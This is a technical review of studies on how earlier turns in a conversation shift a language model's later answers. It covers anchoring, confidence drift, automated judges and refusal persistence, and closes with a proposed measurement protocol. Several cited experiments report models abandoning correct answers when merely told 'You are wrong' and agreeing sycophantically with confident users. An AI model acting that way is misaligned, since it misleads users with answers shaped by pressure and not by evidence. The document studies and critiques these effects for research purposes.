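A second control gives more convincing evidence that Gemma was not just copying a letter. When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). If Gemma had only been copying, it should have kept the visible answer more often, whoever had supplied it.

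Jhang's results on preselected options are consistent with this. When the prompt said that one of two options had been filled in at random, the tests confirmed no effect on the models' judgement of which was better, but advice from an independent adviser had a large effect. Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that the bias grew when models perceived themselves as controlling the choice.

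A model can treat an answer as its own even if it didn't produce it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each of the four options of an exam question in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked six open models how likely that option was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. These answers included wrong ones that the model might never have chosen. An experimenter who writes a forced history into the assistant's turns can therefore expect at least some of this effect.

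### Confidence over neutral follow-up turns

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence after a single further prompt, while Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, looked for a gradual change over five turns. Each model gave a first answer and then received four neutral requests, such as one for more detail, with its earlier replies still in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, but neither change was statistically significant.

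The study used only 15 questions per model, five of each type. Almost all of Claude's drop in confidence came from the five open-ended questions, where it fell from about 87% to 78%. On factual questions, its confidence started near 100% and hardly changed.

Harshavardhan also reports changes in *calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but these are hard to trust. In a control that asked the same question five times in separate sessions, Gemini's error fell from 0.327 to 0.005 by the second session. A model that starts each session fresh can't improve between sessions, so the measure was probably unstable. The confidence results don't support the idea that current models grow steadily surer of an answer as they elaborate on it, but there are too few results to rule it out.

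### When models abandon an answer

Models that keep an answer when unchallenged may abandon it under very mild pressure. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) followed each question with nine repetitions of "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The first table shows accuracy on mathematics questions at the first turn and at the later turn where accuracy was lowest.

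| Model | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |

When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without challenging its answer, accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the challenge caused most of the loss.

In a second test, five follow-ups combined the same phrases with a reworded question. After "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on mathematics, while GPT-4o fell only from 89.5% to 84.1% on general exam questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

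Accuracy understates how often the answers change, because some changes correct a mistake. He and colleagues describe the process with two numbers: *p*, the chance that a right answer turns wrong at the next turn, and *q*, the chance that a wrong one turns right. In the long run, accuracy settles at

*q* / (*p* + *q*).

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, accuracy settles at 33%, however high it was at the start. A model that gets most questions wrong can even become more accurate by switching answers at random. On a very hard exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by roughly 2 points over the follow-up turns, from about 10%.

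The formula assumes that *p* and *q* stay the same from turn to turn. If answers became more entrenched with each repetition, both would shrink. The formula predicted GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy at the tenth turn to within 0.4 points after "Think again", and Gemini's to within 3.8. So these models showed no clear sign of the self-reinforcement that exact repetition produces when they were challenged, although overall accuracy is a coarse measure of it.

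### What favours holding and what favours switching

Contrary advice moved Gemma too far. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 56%,

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to contrary advice about 2.6 times as strongly as this rule requires. A reaction of that size would take the confidence in the example down to 27%, and the model would switch. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect.

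Even advice no better than a coin flip could change an answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma followed an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-way questions more often than not, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. With a 70% accurate adviser, the threshold was 96%, when it should have been 70%.

A single formula can therefore account for both keeping and switching answers. Kumaran and colleagues fitted one that combines the model's initial confidence, the advice and whether the first answer is visible. They fitted it to factual questions, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems. A visible first answer added 1.35 to the log-odds, enough to raise 50% confidence to 79%, or 90% to 97%. This favours keeping the answer, but strong contrary advice can outweigh it, especially if the model was unsure to begin with.

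GPT-4o gave up 84% of its visible answers about latitudes, but on exam questions it lost only about 5 points of accuracy when told that it was wrong. The difficulty of the questions helps explain the difference. Kumaran and colleagues deliberately made the latitude questions hard for GPT-4o, and their adviser had a stated accuracy and named a specific alternative. The exam study, by He and colleagues, used questions that GPT-4o mostly answered correctly, let it reason step by step, and gave it no alternative answer to adopt. That study also measured only the change in accuracy, which misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

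The purpose of the question also matters, because a repeated question about a fact gives the model no reason to change its answer, unlike the repeated requests for a random digit described earlier.

In the forest story, if the same menu appeared again without comment, the model would be more likely to pick A if its earlier A was still visible in the assistant's turn. A companion who asked "Are you sure?" could prompt a switch, and a companion who recommended the ridge would be more likely to prompt one, because the paths are about equally good and the model has little reason to be confident in the river.

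## How an earlier answer shifts answers to different questions

In the anchoring experiments, the model's first answer and its later judgement usually concerned the same question. In most interactive systems, the model instead goes on to a different question. The traveller in the forest story decides whether to cross a bridge and then whether to trust a stranger, and an automated marker goes from one essay to the next. An earlier answer can still affect a later one, but it doesn't always make the model repeat itself. In many models, a "Yes" to one question usually makes a "Yes" to the next less likely.

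### One word changed in the conversation

Armstrong inserted a Yes or No as the model's previous answer and measured how its next answer changed. The experiment used 22 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It covered 120 topics (activities, foods, animals and social groups), with six yes/no questions about each. For chess, these included whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is an art form. Pairing each topic's questions in both orders gave 30 pairs per topic and 3,600 in total.

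Each conversation first told the model to answer in one word, as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Then came a question, the inserted answer and a second question about the same topic. The *coupling* between the two questions is the difference that the inserted word makes:

coupling = log-odds of Yes after a first Yes − log-odds of Yes after a first No.

If the model gives Yes a 73% chance after a first Yes and a 50% chance after a first No, the log-odds of Yes are 1 and 0, and the coupling is the difference between them, +1. A positive coupling means a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No, and a negative coupling means it is less likely.

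Qwen3 0.6B, one of the smallest models, came close to copying its first answer. Its coupling was positive for essentially every pair, and changing the first answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 71 percentage points on average. In the other 21 models, the average change was between 6 and 22 points, and a first Yes often made a second Yes less likely. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had positive coupling.

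The content of the questions can't explain why most tuned models had mostly negative couplings. Only a few of the question pairs exclude each other, as when calling a tomato a fruit gives someone a reason to deny that it is a vegetable, and the three base models had mostly positive couplings on the same questions.

A large coupling doesn't always change the answer. In about two thirds of the cases, the instruction-tuned models gave their second answer a probability of at least 99% when they answered that question without the first. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 99% only to 93%.

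### A shared direction inside the model

At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded the state at the first answer when that answer was Yes and when it was No, then subtracted the No state from the Yes state. Armstrong calls the resulting direction the question's *commitment direction*. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models and was generally higher in larger ones.

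The directions also had a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them over many questions to get one shared direction per model, then removed it with the edit

new state = *h* − ((*h* · *u*) − *m*)*u*.

Here *h* is the original state, *u* is the shared direction with length 1, and *h* · *u* measures how far the state lies along that direction. The edit replaces this value with *m*, its average in ordinary text, and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. After the edit, this direction carries no information about whether the first answer was Yes or No.

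Removing the direction left at most 15% of the coupling in any model. When Armstrong split the pairs by how confident the model was about the second question, at most 17% remained in any group. Removing a random direction instead left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models.

The edit removes so much because it covers every token and a range of layers. When Armstrong removed the direction only at the answer token and in one layer, 16–88% of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models, because some of the information had already reached later tokens, where the full edit also removes it.

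In some models, the direction encodes more than the previous answer. After the edit, Qwen3 4B changed its answer to 34% of questions asked on their own. Qwen3 1.7B changed 40% in the version of the edit that left the first token of the text unchanged. In these two models, the edit seems to disturb yes/no answers in general, which weakens the case that it isolates the effect of earlier answers. In the version that left the first token unchanged, 16 of the 19 tuned models kept at least 90% of their standalone answers.

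Leaving the first token unchanged matters because many models direct most of their attention to it. When the edit included that token, Gemma 2 27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal level. When the edit left the token out, perplexity rose by 10% in Gemma 2 27B and by at most 1.3% in the other tuned models.

### Why the same record can have opposite effects

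The shared direction records whether the first answer was Yes or No, but its effect depends on how the model uses that record when it answers the second question. Suppose a first Yes puts the model's state 2 units further along the direction than a first No (these numbers are invented). The coupling is +1 for a second question where each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds of Yes, and −1 for one where each unit subtracts 0.5, even though the model records the first answer the same way in both cases.

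Armstrong measured this by moving the model's internal state a fixed distance along the direction and checking which way the second answer shifted. This shift predicted the coupling between the two answers in nearly all the models tested, with Qwen3 32B as the main exception. The coupling depended little on how strongly the first answer was represented along the direction.

Instruction tuning increased the number of questions on which an earlier answer had the reverse effect. The table compares each base model with its tuned version. The last two rows show assistants built on the same base model, with the later release second.

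| Model | Positive couplings, base | Positive couplings, tuned | Questions responding in reverse, base | Questions responding in reverse, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93% | 48% | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 44% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 52% | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 74% | 12% | 0% | 96% |

The two Qwen3 assistants are the same size and share a base model, so the difference between them must come from later training. Armstrong doesn't identify which part of that training causes it.

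Changing the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions, can reverse the effect without any training. When Armstrong replaced the survey prompt with one describing a helpful assistant, the share of positive couplings in Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 rose from 12% to 81%. The attention heads that had mattered most under the survey prompt now worked against the coupling. In the five other models Armstrong compared, the share changed by at most 17 percentage points, and mostly the same heads remained important. A history effect measured under one system prompt may therefore differ in size, or even direction, under another.

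The coupling involves more attention heads and layers in larger models. Ten heads accounted for all of it in the three smallest tuned models, but for only 28–40% of it in the models with 70 billion parameters or more. Switching off a few heads in these larger models would therefore leave much of the effect in place.

### Verdicts after a series of verdicts

Armstrong's conversations contain one earlier answer, but an automated judge may have dozens in its context, because sending many items through one conversation can be cheaper than starting a new one for each. In *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), Temkit (2026) tested how those earlier answers affect the next verdict. The detailed results cover 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Temkit later added a twelfth.

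The models judged whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared both alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. About 90% of the earlier verdicts were "no" in one condition and "yes" in another, and a third condition had equal numbers of each. The models judged every item ten times in each condition at temperature 1.

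For each condition, Temkit computed the score

P(counted answer | history) − P(counted answer | no history).

The counted answer is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two, so a positive score after a one-sided history means the model went along with it. Yet Temkit's summary presents the negative overall score as evidence that models conform to their history. The scores for the separate conditions are clearer than the overall score.

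| Earlier verdicts | Counted answer | Average score | Change from no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" | −0.107 | "No" 10.7 points less likely |
| Balanced | "No" | −0.097 | "No" 9.7 points less likely |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" | +0.049 | "Yes" 4.9 points more likely |

According to the definition, all three histories made "yes" more likely, although Temkit writes that any history pushes models towards "no". Two other results in the paper support the definition. When GPT-4.1 Nano reviewed code with no history, it gave "yes" an average probability of 13%, which rose after both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories. The same model rejected a comment attacking a company and its CEO ten times out of ten when it saw the comment alone, but approved it every time after ten mostly-no verdicts. The score for that item is −1.00, which Temkit explains as the model moving away from its history.

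Comparing the histories with each other cancels out any effect they share. "Yes" was most likely after mostly-no histories and least likely after mostly-yes ones, so on average the verdicts moved slightly away from the earlier ones. For borderline items, Temkit's statistical model implies a gap of about 17 points between these two kinds of history.

Either the earlier items or the earlier answers could explain this. The verdicts in the histories were correct, so a history of mostly "no" verdicts also contained mostly bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals. Mediocre code may look better after ten terrible examples. Because the items and answers changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects on the next verdict.

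The pooled score of about −0.05 can't show conformity either, because a negative score can arise even if the balance of earlier verdicts has no effect. A judge that became 9 points more likely to say "yes" after any set of earlier verdicts would score −0.09, −0.09 and +0.09 in the three conditions, which averages −0.03. The pooled result is also fragile, because about 7% of replies contained no clear verdict, and Temkit calculates that the least favourable assumption about them would shrink the standardised effect by about 85%.

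Qwen3 4B probably went along with its history, although Temkit describes it as moving against it. Temkit bases that description on the model's average score, which was positive (+0.025) while most models had negative scores. Temkit also reports that Qwen3 4B stood out at every length of mostly-no history. If its scores there were positive, then by the definition of the score it said "no" more often after seeing mostly "no", while the other models moved away from their histories.

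### Uncertainty and the length of the history

The effect was larger on items that the model judged less consistently. The average score was −0.041 on items that a model had judged the same way all ten times without a history, and −0.127 on items where its verdicts had been most divided. This matches the finding that option order matters most on close calls.

Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between a model's uncertainty about an item and the size of its shift in either direction. Part of that correlation comes from sampling noise. If a model says "yes" half the time, two sets of ten verdicts will differ by about 18 points on average even when nothing has changed, while two sets from a model that always gives the same verdict won't differ. The signed averages are better evidence, because random differences in the two directions tend to cancel.

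Lengthening the history from 5 earlier items to 50 changed the average score by only about 0.002, and there was no substantial trend within any of the three conditions. Temkit concludes that a model recognises the pattern of verdicts within a few turns. But the effect that levels off by the fifth turn may come from having any earlier examples at all, since balanced histories, which have no such pattern, shifted the verdicts almost as much as mostly-no ones.

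Temkit tested whether it matters where one-sided verdicts appear in the history. In a history of 50 items, Temkit placed five mostly-no verdicts at the start, at the end or spread throughout, and made the other 45 balanced. The average scores were almost identical, at −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. Temkit takes this to mean that five biased turns are enough to shift later answers wherever they occur. This test also lacks a comparison with a history of 50 balanced items, which might have produced a similar score.

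### Conversations as two-state chains

Armstrong and Temkit wrote the earlier answers themselves, but in *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) had the models generate them, apart from one demonstration at the start. They ran three open models on six sets of questions, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each pairing of model and question set, using greedy decoding. The questions tested whether a model refused a request, gave a false answer or behaved sycophantically.

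They treated each conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. For refusal, the two states are "refused" and "answered". A *transition matrix* holds the four probabilities of going from either state to either state. Its *trace* is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put:

trace = P(refuses | just refused) + P(answers | just answered).

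If the previous reply doesn't matter and the model refuses a share *p* of requests, the trace is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. A trace above 1 means the model tends to repeat its previous behaviour. The trace minus 1 is the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after an answer.

On Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky requests, the models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer. The trace, which adds the probabilities of repeating a refusal and repeating an answer, is therefore 0.89 + 0.70 = 1.59. If those probabilities stayed constant, a run of refusals would last about nine turns on average.

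The mean trace over all six sets was 1.31. Simhi and colleagues call this persistence a carryover effect and conclude that the history biases what the model does next. They found broadly similar values for two commercial models on the sets that didn't involve refusal, with traces from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

### Similar questions can produce the same pattern

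The researchers built these conversations by starting with a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar unused one, so consecutive questions were similar. A model that refuses one request about making weapons will probably refuse another, whether or not the first refusal is in its context.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that half of all requests are dangerous and half are harmless, and that a model with no memory refuses 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. If each conversation contains only one kind, 90% of refusals occur in dangerous conversations and 10% in harmless ones. The chance that another refusal follows is

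0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The same calculation applies to answers, so the trace is 1.64. That is higher than any of the six averages in the study, even though history has no effect on this model's answers. If the requests came in random order, the trace would be exactly 1.

Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, and they also ran a smaller test that held the current question fixed. They cut the pool to 200 questions so that Llama 3.1 8B was asked the same question in several conversations, sometimes after showing the behaviour and sometimes after not showing it. The last column below adds the probabilities they report in this test for repeating the behaviour and for continuing not to show it.

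| Question set | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous state (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| False answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
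| False answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Shuffling lowered the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues infer that carryover needs a coherent conversation, but the trace would also fall if similar questions had caused most of the persistence. They also found that a similar immediately preceding question was enough to restore the pattern, which fits both explanations too.

The fixed-question test is more informative. Its mean is about 1.10, so history does seem to matter, though probably much less than the mean of 1.31 suggests. The ranking also changes. Refusal had the highest traces in the main experiment, but almost all of the excess on Do-Not-Answer disappears when the question stays the same, while sycophancy keeps more of its excess. The comparison is rough because this test used one model and the other two columns average three models.

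Another result supports the idea that context has some effect. In the conversations with similar questions, Llama gave both kinds of response to between 9% and 33% of the questions it was asked more than once, depending on the question set. Under greedy decoding, only the earlier text or rounding differences could have changed the response. But the earlier questions differed as well as the earlier answers, so this result can't isolate the effect of the answers. The fixed-question test has the same limitation.

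### The angle between refusing and answering

Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the open models for a counterpart to persistence. They averaged a model's internal states at the first token of its refusals, did the same for its answers, and measured the angle between the two averages. They report average angles of 52° and 42° for the two refusal sets, 22° and 25° for sycophancy, and 11° for both sets of factual questions.

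Larger angles went with higher traces, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers call this a "geometric trap" and argue that a model tends to keep its current behaviour because changing it requires a large shift in its internal state. When a model did switch, its state turned through only 77% of the full angle on average. They interpret the remaining 23% as a remnant of the previous behaviour.

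Shuffling the conversations removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same. This casts doubt on the trap, since a large angle isn't enough to make a model persist. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that a model represents refusal distinctly and, if it refuses one request, also refuses similar ones. False answers depend more on whether the model knows a particular fact, and neighbouring questions may depend on different facts. Refusal would then have both the larger angle and the higher trace, even if no reply influenced the next.

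The incomplete turns have a similar alternative explanation. In a series of similar questions, a switch is likely to happen at a borderline question, where the internal state may lie between the two averages anyway. After shuffling, the turns covered about 89% of the full angle. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't show causation. A direct test would change the internal state and check whether the behaviour persisted, much as Armstrong did by removing the commitment direction.

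### What forced answers can establish

A model's answers to two questions can match even when the first answer doesn't affect the second. A model would probably say that rock climbing, one of Armstrong's topics, is both a sport and physically demanding, and that crossword solving, another of the topics, is neither. The two answers would match for each topic even in separate sessions, because both depend on the activity. Armstrong instead forces the first answer, asking whether rock climbing is physically demanding once after a Yes and once after a No, so the activity can't explain a difference between the two replies.

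Another of Temkit's experiments shows how a trend across a sequence of answers can mislead. Three models judged 21 items in one conversation, starting with seven good items, then seven borderline and seven bad ones. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14, which Temkit attributes to the growing conversation history. But the clearly bad items begin at about that point, so a judge with no memory of earlier items would show a similar rise. The verdicts showed no significant overall shift from separate judgements of the same items.

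Armstrong lists as a limitation that the models didn't generate their own first answers. This matters less for one-word answers without written reasoning, because an inserted Yes leaves the same text in the context as a generated one. The limitation matters more for longer answers, because a model that chose Yes itself would also have written reasons for it.

Forced answers do give equal weight to replies that a model would often give and replies that it would almost never give, such as that chess isn't a game. Estimating the effect in ordinary conversations requires the probability of each first answer. Suppose a model says Yes to the first question 90% of the time, and then says Yes to the second 70% of the time after a Yes and 40% after a No. It will say Yes to the second question in

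0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 67%

of conversations. The effect of the first answer is 30 points, but the No that would reveal it occurs in only one conversation in ten.

Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, obtains both kinds of figure by recording the probability of each first answer, then writing each possible answer into the model's turn and recording the probabilities of the answers to the second question. Kang does this for both orders of the questions. The model replies with A or B, and a legend in every turn shows which answer each letter stands for. A second version swaps the letters to control for label bias.

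In both Kang's and Armstrong's designs, a model that repeats the meaning of its first answer also repeats the same letter or word. A positive history effect could therefore come from consistency or from copying a token. Changing the legend between the first and second questions would distinguish the two explanations, because repeating the same answer would then require using the other letter.

When the meaning of an earlier answer shifts a later one, the shift isn't necessarily an error. Armstrong's main prompt has the model answer as one member of the public, and a person who has just said that most politicians are honest is more likely to call them trustworthy. The first answer is then evidence about which person the model is supposed to represent. This reasoning doesn't apply when an automated judge's verdict on one essay affects its verdict on the next.

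## Measuring the effect of earlier selections

A developer who finds ten A's in a row in the forest story's log can't tell from the run alone whether the earlier A's caused the later ones. If the model picks A 90% of the time regardless of its earlier picks, the probability of ten in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If it picks A 60% of the time, the probability is 0.6%. The run is therefore good evidence against a weak constant preference, but not against a strong one. A history effect could also explain it. In the earlier two-path example, where A starts at 60% and each A adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the next, the probability of ten A's in a row is 24%, not far below the 35% for a constant 90% preference.

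A run found by searching a long log is even weaker evidence. If a model picks A 60% of the time regardless of its earlier choices, a 100-turn story has about a one-in-five chance of containing ten consecutive A's.

Separate first turns would help distinguish a model that picks A 90% of the time from one that picks it 60% of the time, since 50 of them should give about 45 A's from the first model and 30 from the second. But to measure a history effect, the developer has to change the history and keep the final menu the same.

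### Five contexts for the same menu

The test below combines five conditions from several published experiments. None of those experiments used all five, so the combined protocol is untested.

| What comes before the final menu | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh call) | The default choice |
| *k* turns of unrelated filler, with no picks | The effect of any earlier conversation |
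| *k* picks spread evenly over the options | The effect of having picked at all |
| *k* picks of one option | The effect of repeating that option |
| The model's own *k* picks | What happens in normal use |

In the filler, balanced and forced conditions, the developer writes the earlier turns. Six trips along the river would normally fill the story with water, boats and fish, which could influence the next choice by themselves. Using a neutral line after every pick, such as "The traveller walks on", avoids this. A second version with the real narration then shows the total effect players would see. For a history with a single pick, Armstrong's one-token change is a good standard.

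Balanced histories should be in random order. After A, B, C, A, B, C, a model may pick A to continue the pattern. Each option should also come last equally often across histories, so that recency bias doesn't favour one of them.

The filler condition can matter. Temkit left it out, and notes that the shift after balanced histories could therefore come from any earlier conversation or only from one that contains judgements. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a study of how small models read off the answer to worked arithmetic, filler without numbers cut a Qwen model's rate of correct answers from 100% to 78% but hardly affected a Llama model (98.2% to 97.8%).

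### Calculating the history effect

For an option *a* and a history of *k* picks, the history effect is

H(*k*) = P(*a* | *a* picked *k* times) − P(*a* | balanced history of length *k*).

The next table works through it with invented figures for option A.

| Earlier turns | After filler | After a balanced history | After only A's | H(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 42% | 55% | +13 points |
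| 6 | 48% | 39% | 61% | +22 points |
| 12 | 48% | 38% | 63% | +25 points |

Compared with a fresh call, a history of twelve A's raises the probability of another A by 13 points, while a balanced history of the same length lowers it by 12. The history effect is the difference between the two, 25 points. Filler accounts for 2 points of the 12-point drop, so most of the drop comes from the presence of earlier picks and not from the length of the conversation.

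With three options, a balanced history of twelve picks contains four A's, four B's and four C's. H(12) therefore measures the effect of replacing the B's and C's with eight more A's. A single earlier pick can't be balanced within one conversation, so at *k* = 1 the baseline is the average over three histories, one for each option.

Percentage points can understate an effect on an option that the model already favours. A rise from 90% to 97% adds 1.28 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 57% adds only 0.28. It is best to report both percentage points and log-odds, and to force each of the three options in turn so that the result doesn't depend on the model's default option. Armstrong's coupling is a similar comparison in log-odds, while the B-score compares fresh calls with natural conversations.

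Plotting H(*k*) against *k* shows whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or changes direction. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) measured how earlier rounds affected models' favouritism towards their own group, using histories of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 rounds. The effect reached its full size after two rounds in some models and after five in others, but was still growing at 10 to 20 rounds in GPT-5.2 and o3. A test at *k* = 10 alone would miss these differences. For the forest menu, reasonable values of *k* would be 0, 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24. Rewording the prompt also changed the size of the effect in that study, especially for smaller models, so the developer should repeat the test with a few wordings.

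An earlier result can also make a model less likely to choose the same option again. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports the probabilities that open models gave to each face of a fair die. Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability almost evenly when the text described a single roll. When the text also reported an earlier roll, the model became more likely to repeat the result for some faces and less likely for others.

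### Running the test

If the model's probabilities are available, the developer can read them directly at the final menu. Armstrong added up the probabilities of each answer word's variants, with and without a leading space and in upper and lower case. Some of the probability may go to other tokens. Mondal and colleagues found that in a task about medical diagnoses, Mistral Small put about 25% of its probability on tokens outside the expected answers, partly because some went to formatting that would put the diagnosis in bold.

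If the model returns only text, the developer has to estimate each option's share of the choices from repeated calls. When the shares are near 50%, detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two conditions with 80% probability takes about 400 calls per condition. The calls should use the same temperature and reasoning setting as the real story, since both can change the result.

Experiments should count invalid replies separately for each condition. Temkit could not extract a verdict from 10.8% of replies given without a history, compared with 7.0% of those given after a history of mostly "no" answers. If the excluded replies would have favoured one option, such a difference can look like an effect of the history.

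### Comparing forced and natural histories

The forced histories give a prediction for natural conversations. Suppose the probability of A is 50% in a fresh call, 60% after one A, 70% after two, and 75% after three or four. Five A's should then open a natural conversation in

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 12%

of cases. If 40% of natural conversations open that way, the forced histories are missing something, perhaps the reasons the model writes for its own picks or the details that the real narration adds.

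The developer can test the role of written reasons by copying the model's own reply, including its reasoning, into the forced history. The developer can also attribute the same reply to somebody else. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) showed models their own first reasoning and answer, either as their previous turn or as another participant's solution. In both cases, the models became less likely to give up a correct answer after wrong advice and less likely to correct a wrong answer after good advice. Kumaran and colleagues, by contrast, found that Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Their prompt showed only the answer, so the written reasoning may explain the difference.

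Another approach is to make two copies of a natural conversation after a repeated choice and remove the history from one. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) made this comparison at 868 points where a model revising a text had repeated an earlier draft. On tasks with limits on sentence length, removing the history made Gemma 2 9B 33.3 percentage points more likely to produce a different draft, but made Qwen3 14B 31.7 points less likely. Success on the task hardly changed for either model. In some cases, removing the history recreated the prompt that had first produced the repeated draft. The same could happen in the forest story if A is also the default choice.

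### Finding out what the model repeats

A positive H(*k*) on the usual menu doesn't show whether the model is repeating the content, the letter or the position. If it has picked the river six times as option A on the top line, another A could be a repeat of any of the three. Presenting the rearranged menu from the beginning after those six picks can separate them, because the river, the letter A and the top line then belong to three different options. The figures are again invented.

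| Final menu | A pick here repeats the | After a balanced history | After six A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: B. Cut through the trees | Position | 40% | 28% |
| Second line: A. Take the ridge | Label | 30% | 51% |
| Third line: C. Follow the river | Content | 30% | 21% |

This model is repeating the letter. The shares of the other two options fall only because the three shares must add up to 100%. Both fall to 70% of their previous level, so the history hasn't changed the preference between them. If the model had been repeating the content, the river's share would have risen instead.

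Without the balanced column, the 51% could be an ordinary preference for A, for the ridge or for the middle of the list. Comparing the two histories also accounts for any effect of the unusual letter order, because both end with the same menu.

With only one rearrangement, the letter A always labels the ridge and appears on the middle line, so its effect can't be separated from theirs. In eight possible menus, the river isn't labelled A and neither the river nor the letter A is on the top line. Averaging over all eight removes the letter's link to the ridge and the middle line. Repeating the test with the ridge and then the trees as the forced choice shows whether the result depends on which option was forced.

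*PageRecall* (2026) tested a system on answering questions from research papers. The system chose D, which was always the last option, too often. The researchers moved the option texts between the letters and took a majority vote, which changed four answers and raised accuracy on the test set from 84% to 92%. Because D stayed last throughout, the results don't show whether the system favoured the letter or the position.

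A developer who only wants to separate the effect of letter from that of position can give all three options the same text. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model built for making decisions, used identical options with letters assigned to lines at random. Training on shuffled options had removed most order effects on realistic questions, but the model still chose certain positions more often when the options were identical. Measuring the flip rate on ordinary menus can therefore miss a position bias that appears only when the content gives no reason to choose one option over another.

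The developer can also rearrange the history so that the river appears under a different letter and on a different line at each turn, leaving only the content to repeat. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) used a similar method in a card game with rewards, periodically changing which label belonged to which deck. On average, the model still chose one of the advantageous decks most often, which suggests that it wasn't choosing by label alone, though some order bias remained.

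Even then, a model that repeats the river's name could be copying the words or preferring what they mean. Temkit tried to separate the two by changing "Is this code production-ready?" to "Should this code be rejected?", which reverses the meaning of "yes" and "no". The test used only two models and 21 items each, too few to settle which mattered more. In the forest menu, a paraphrase such as "Keep to the water's edge" would make copying the exact words less useful without changing the choice.

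### Why turns are not independent observations

In the forced conditions, each call supplies one pick and can't influence the others. In a natural conversation, each pick becomes part of the context for the next, so 1,000 turns usually contain less information than 1,000 separate calls.

*Lag-one correlation* measures how closely each turn resembles the one before it. Count a pick of A as 1 and any other pick as 0. If the model picks A 90% of the time after an A and 10% of the time after anything else, the lag-one correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. (For two states, this is the Markov trace used by Simhi and colleagues minus 1.) Under a simple autoregressive model, in which the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further turn, the effective number of observations for estimating a mean is

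n_eff = *n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

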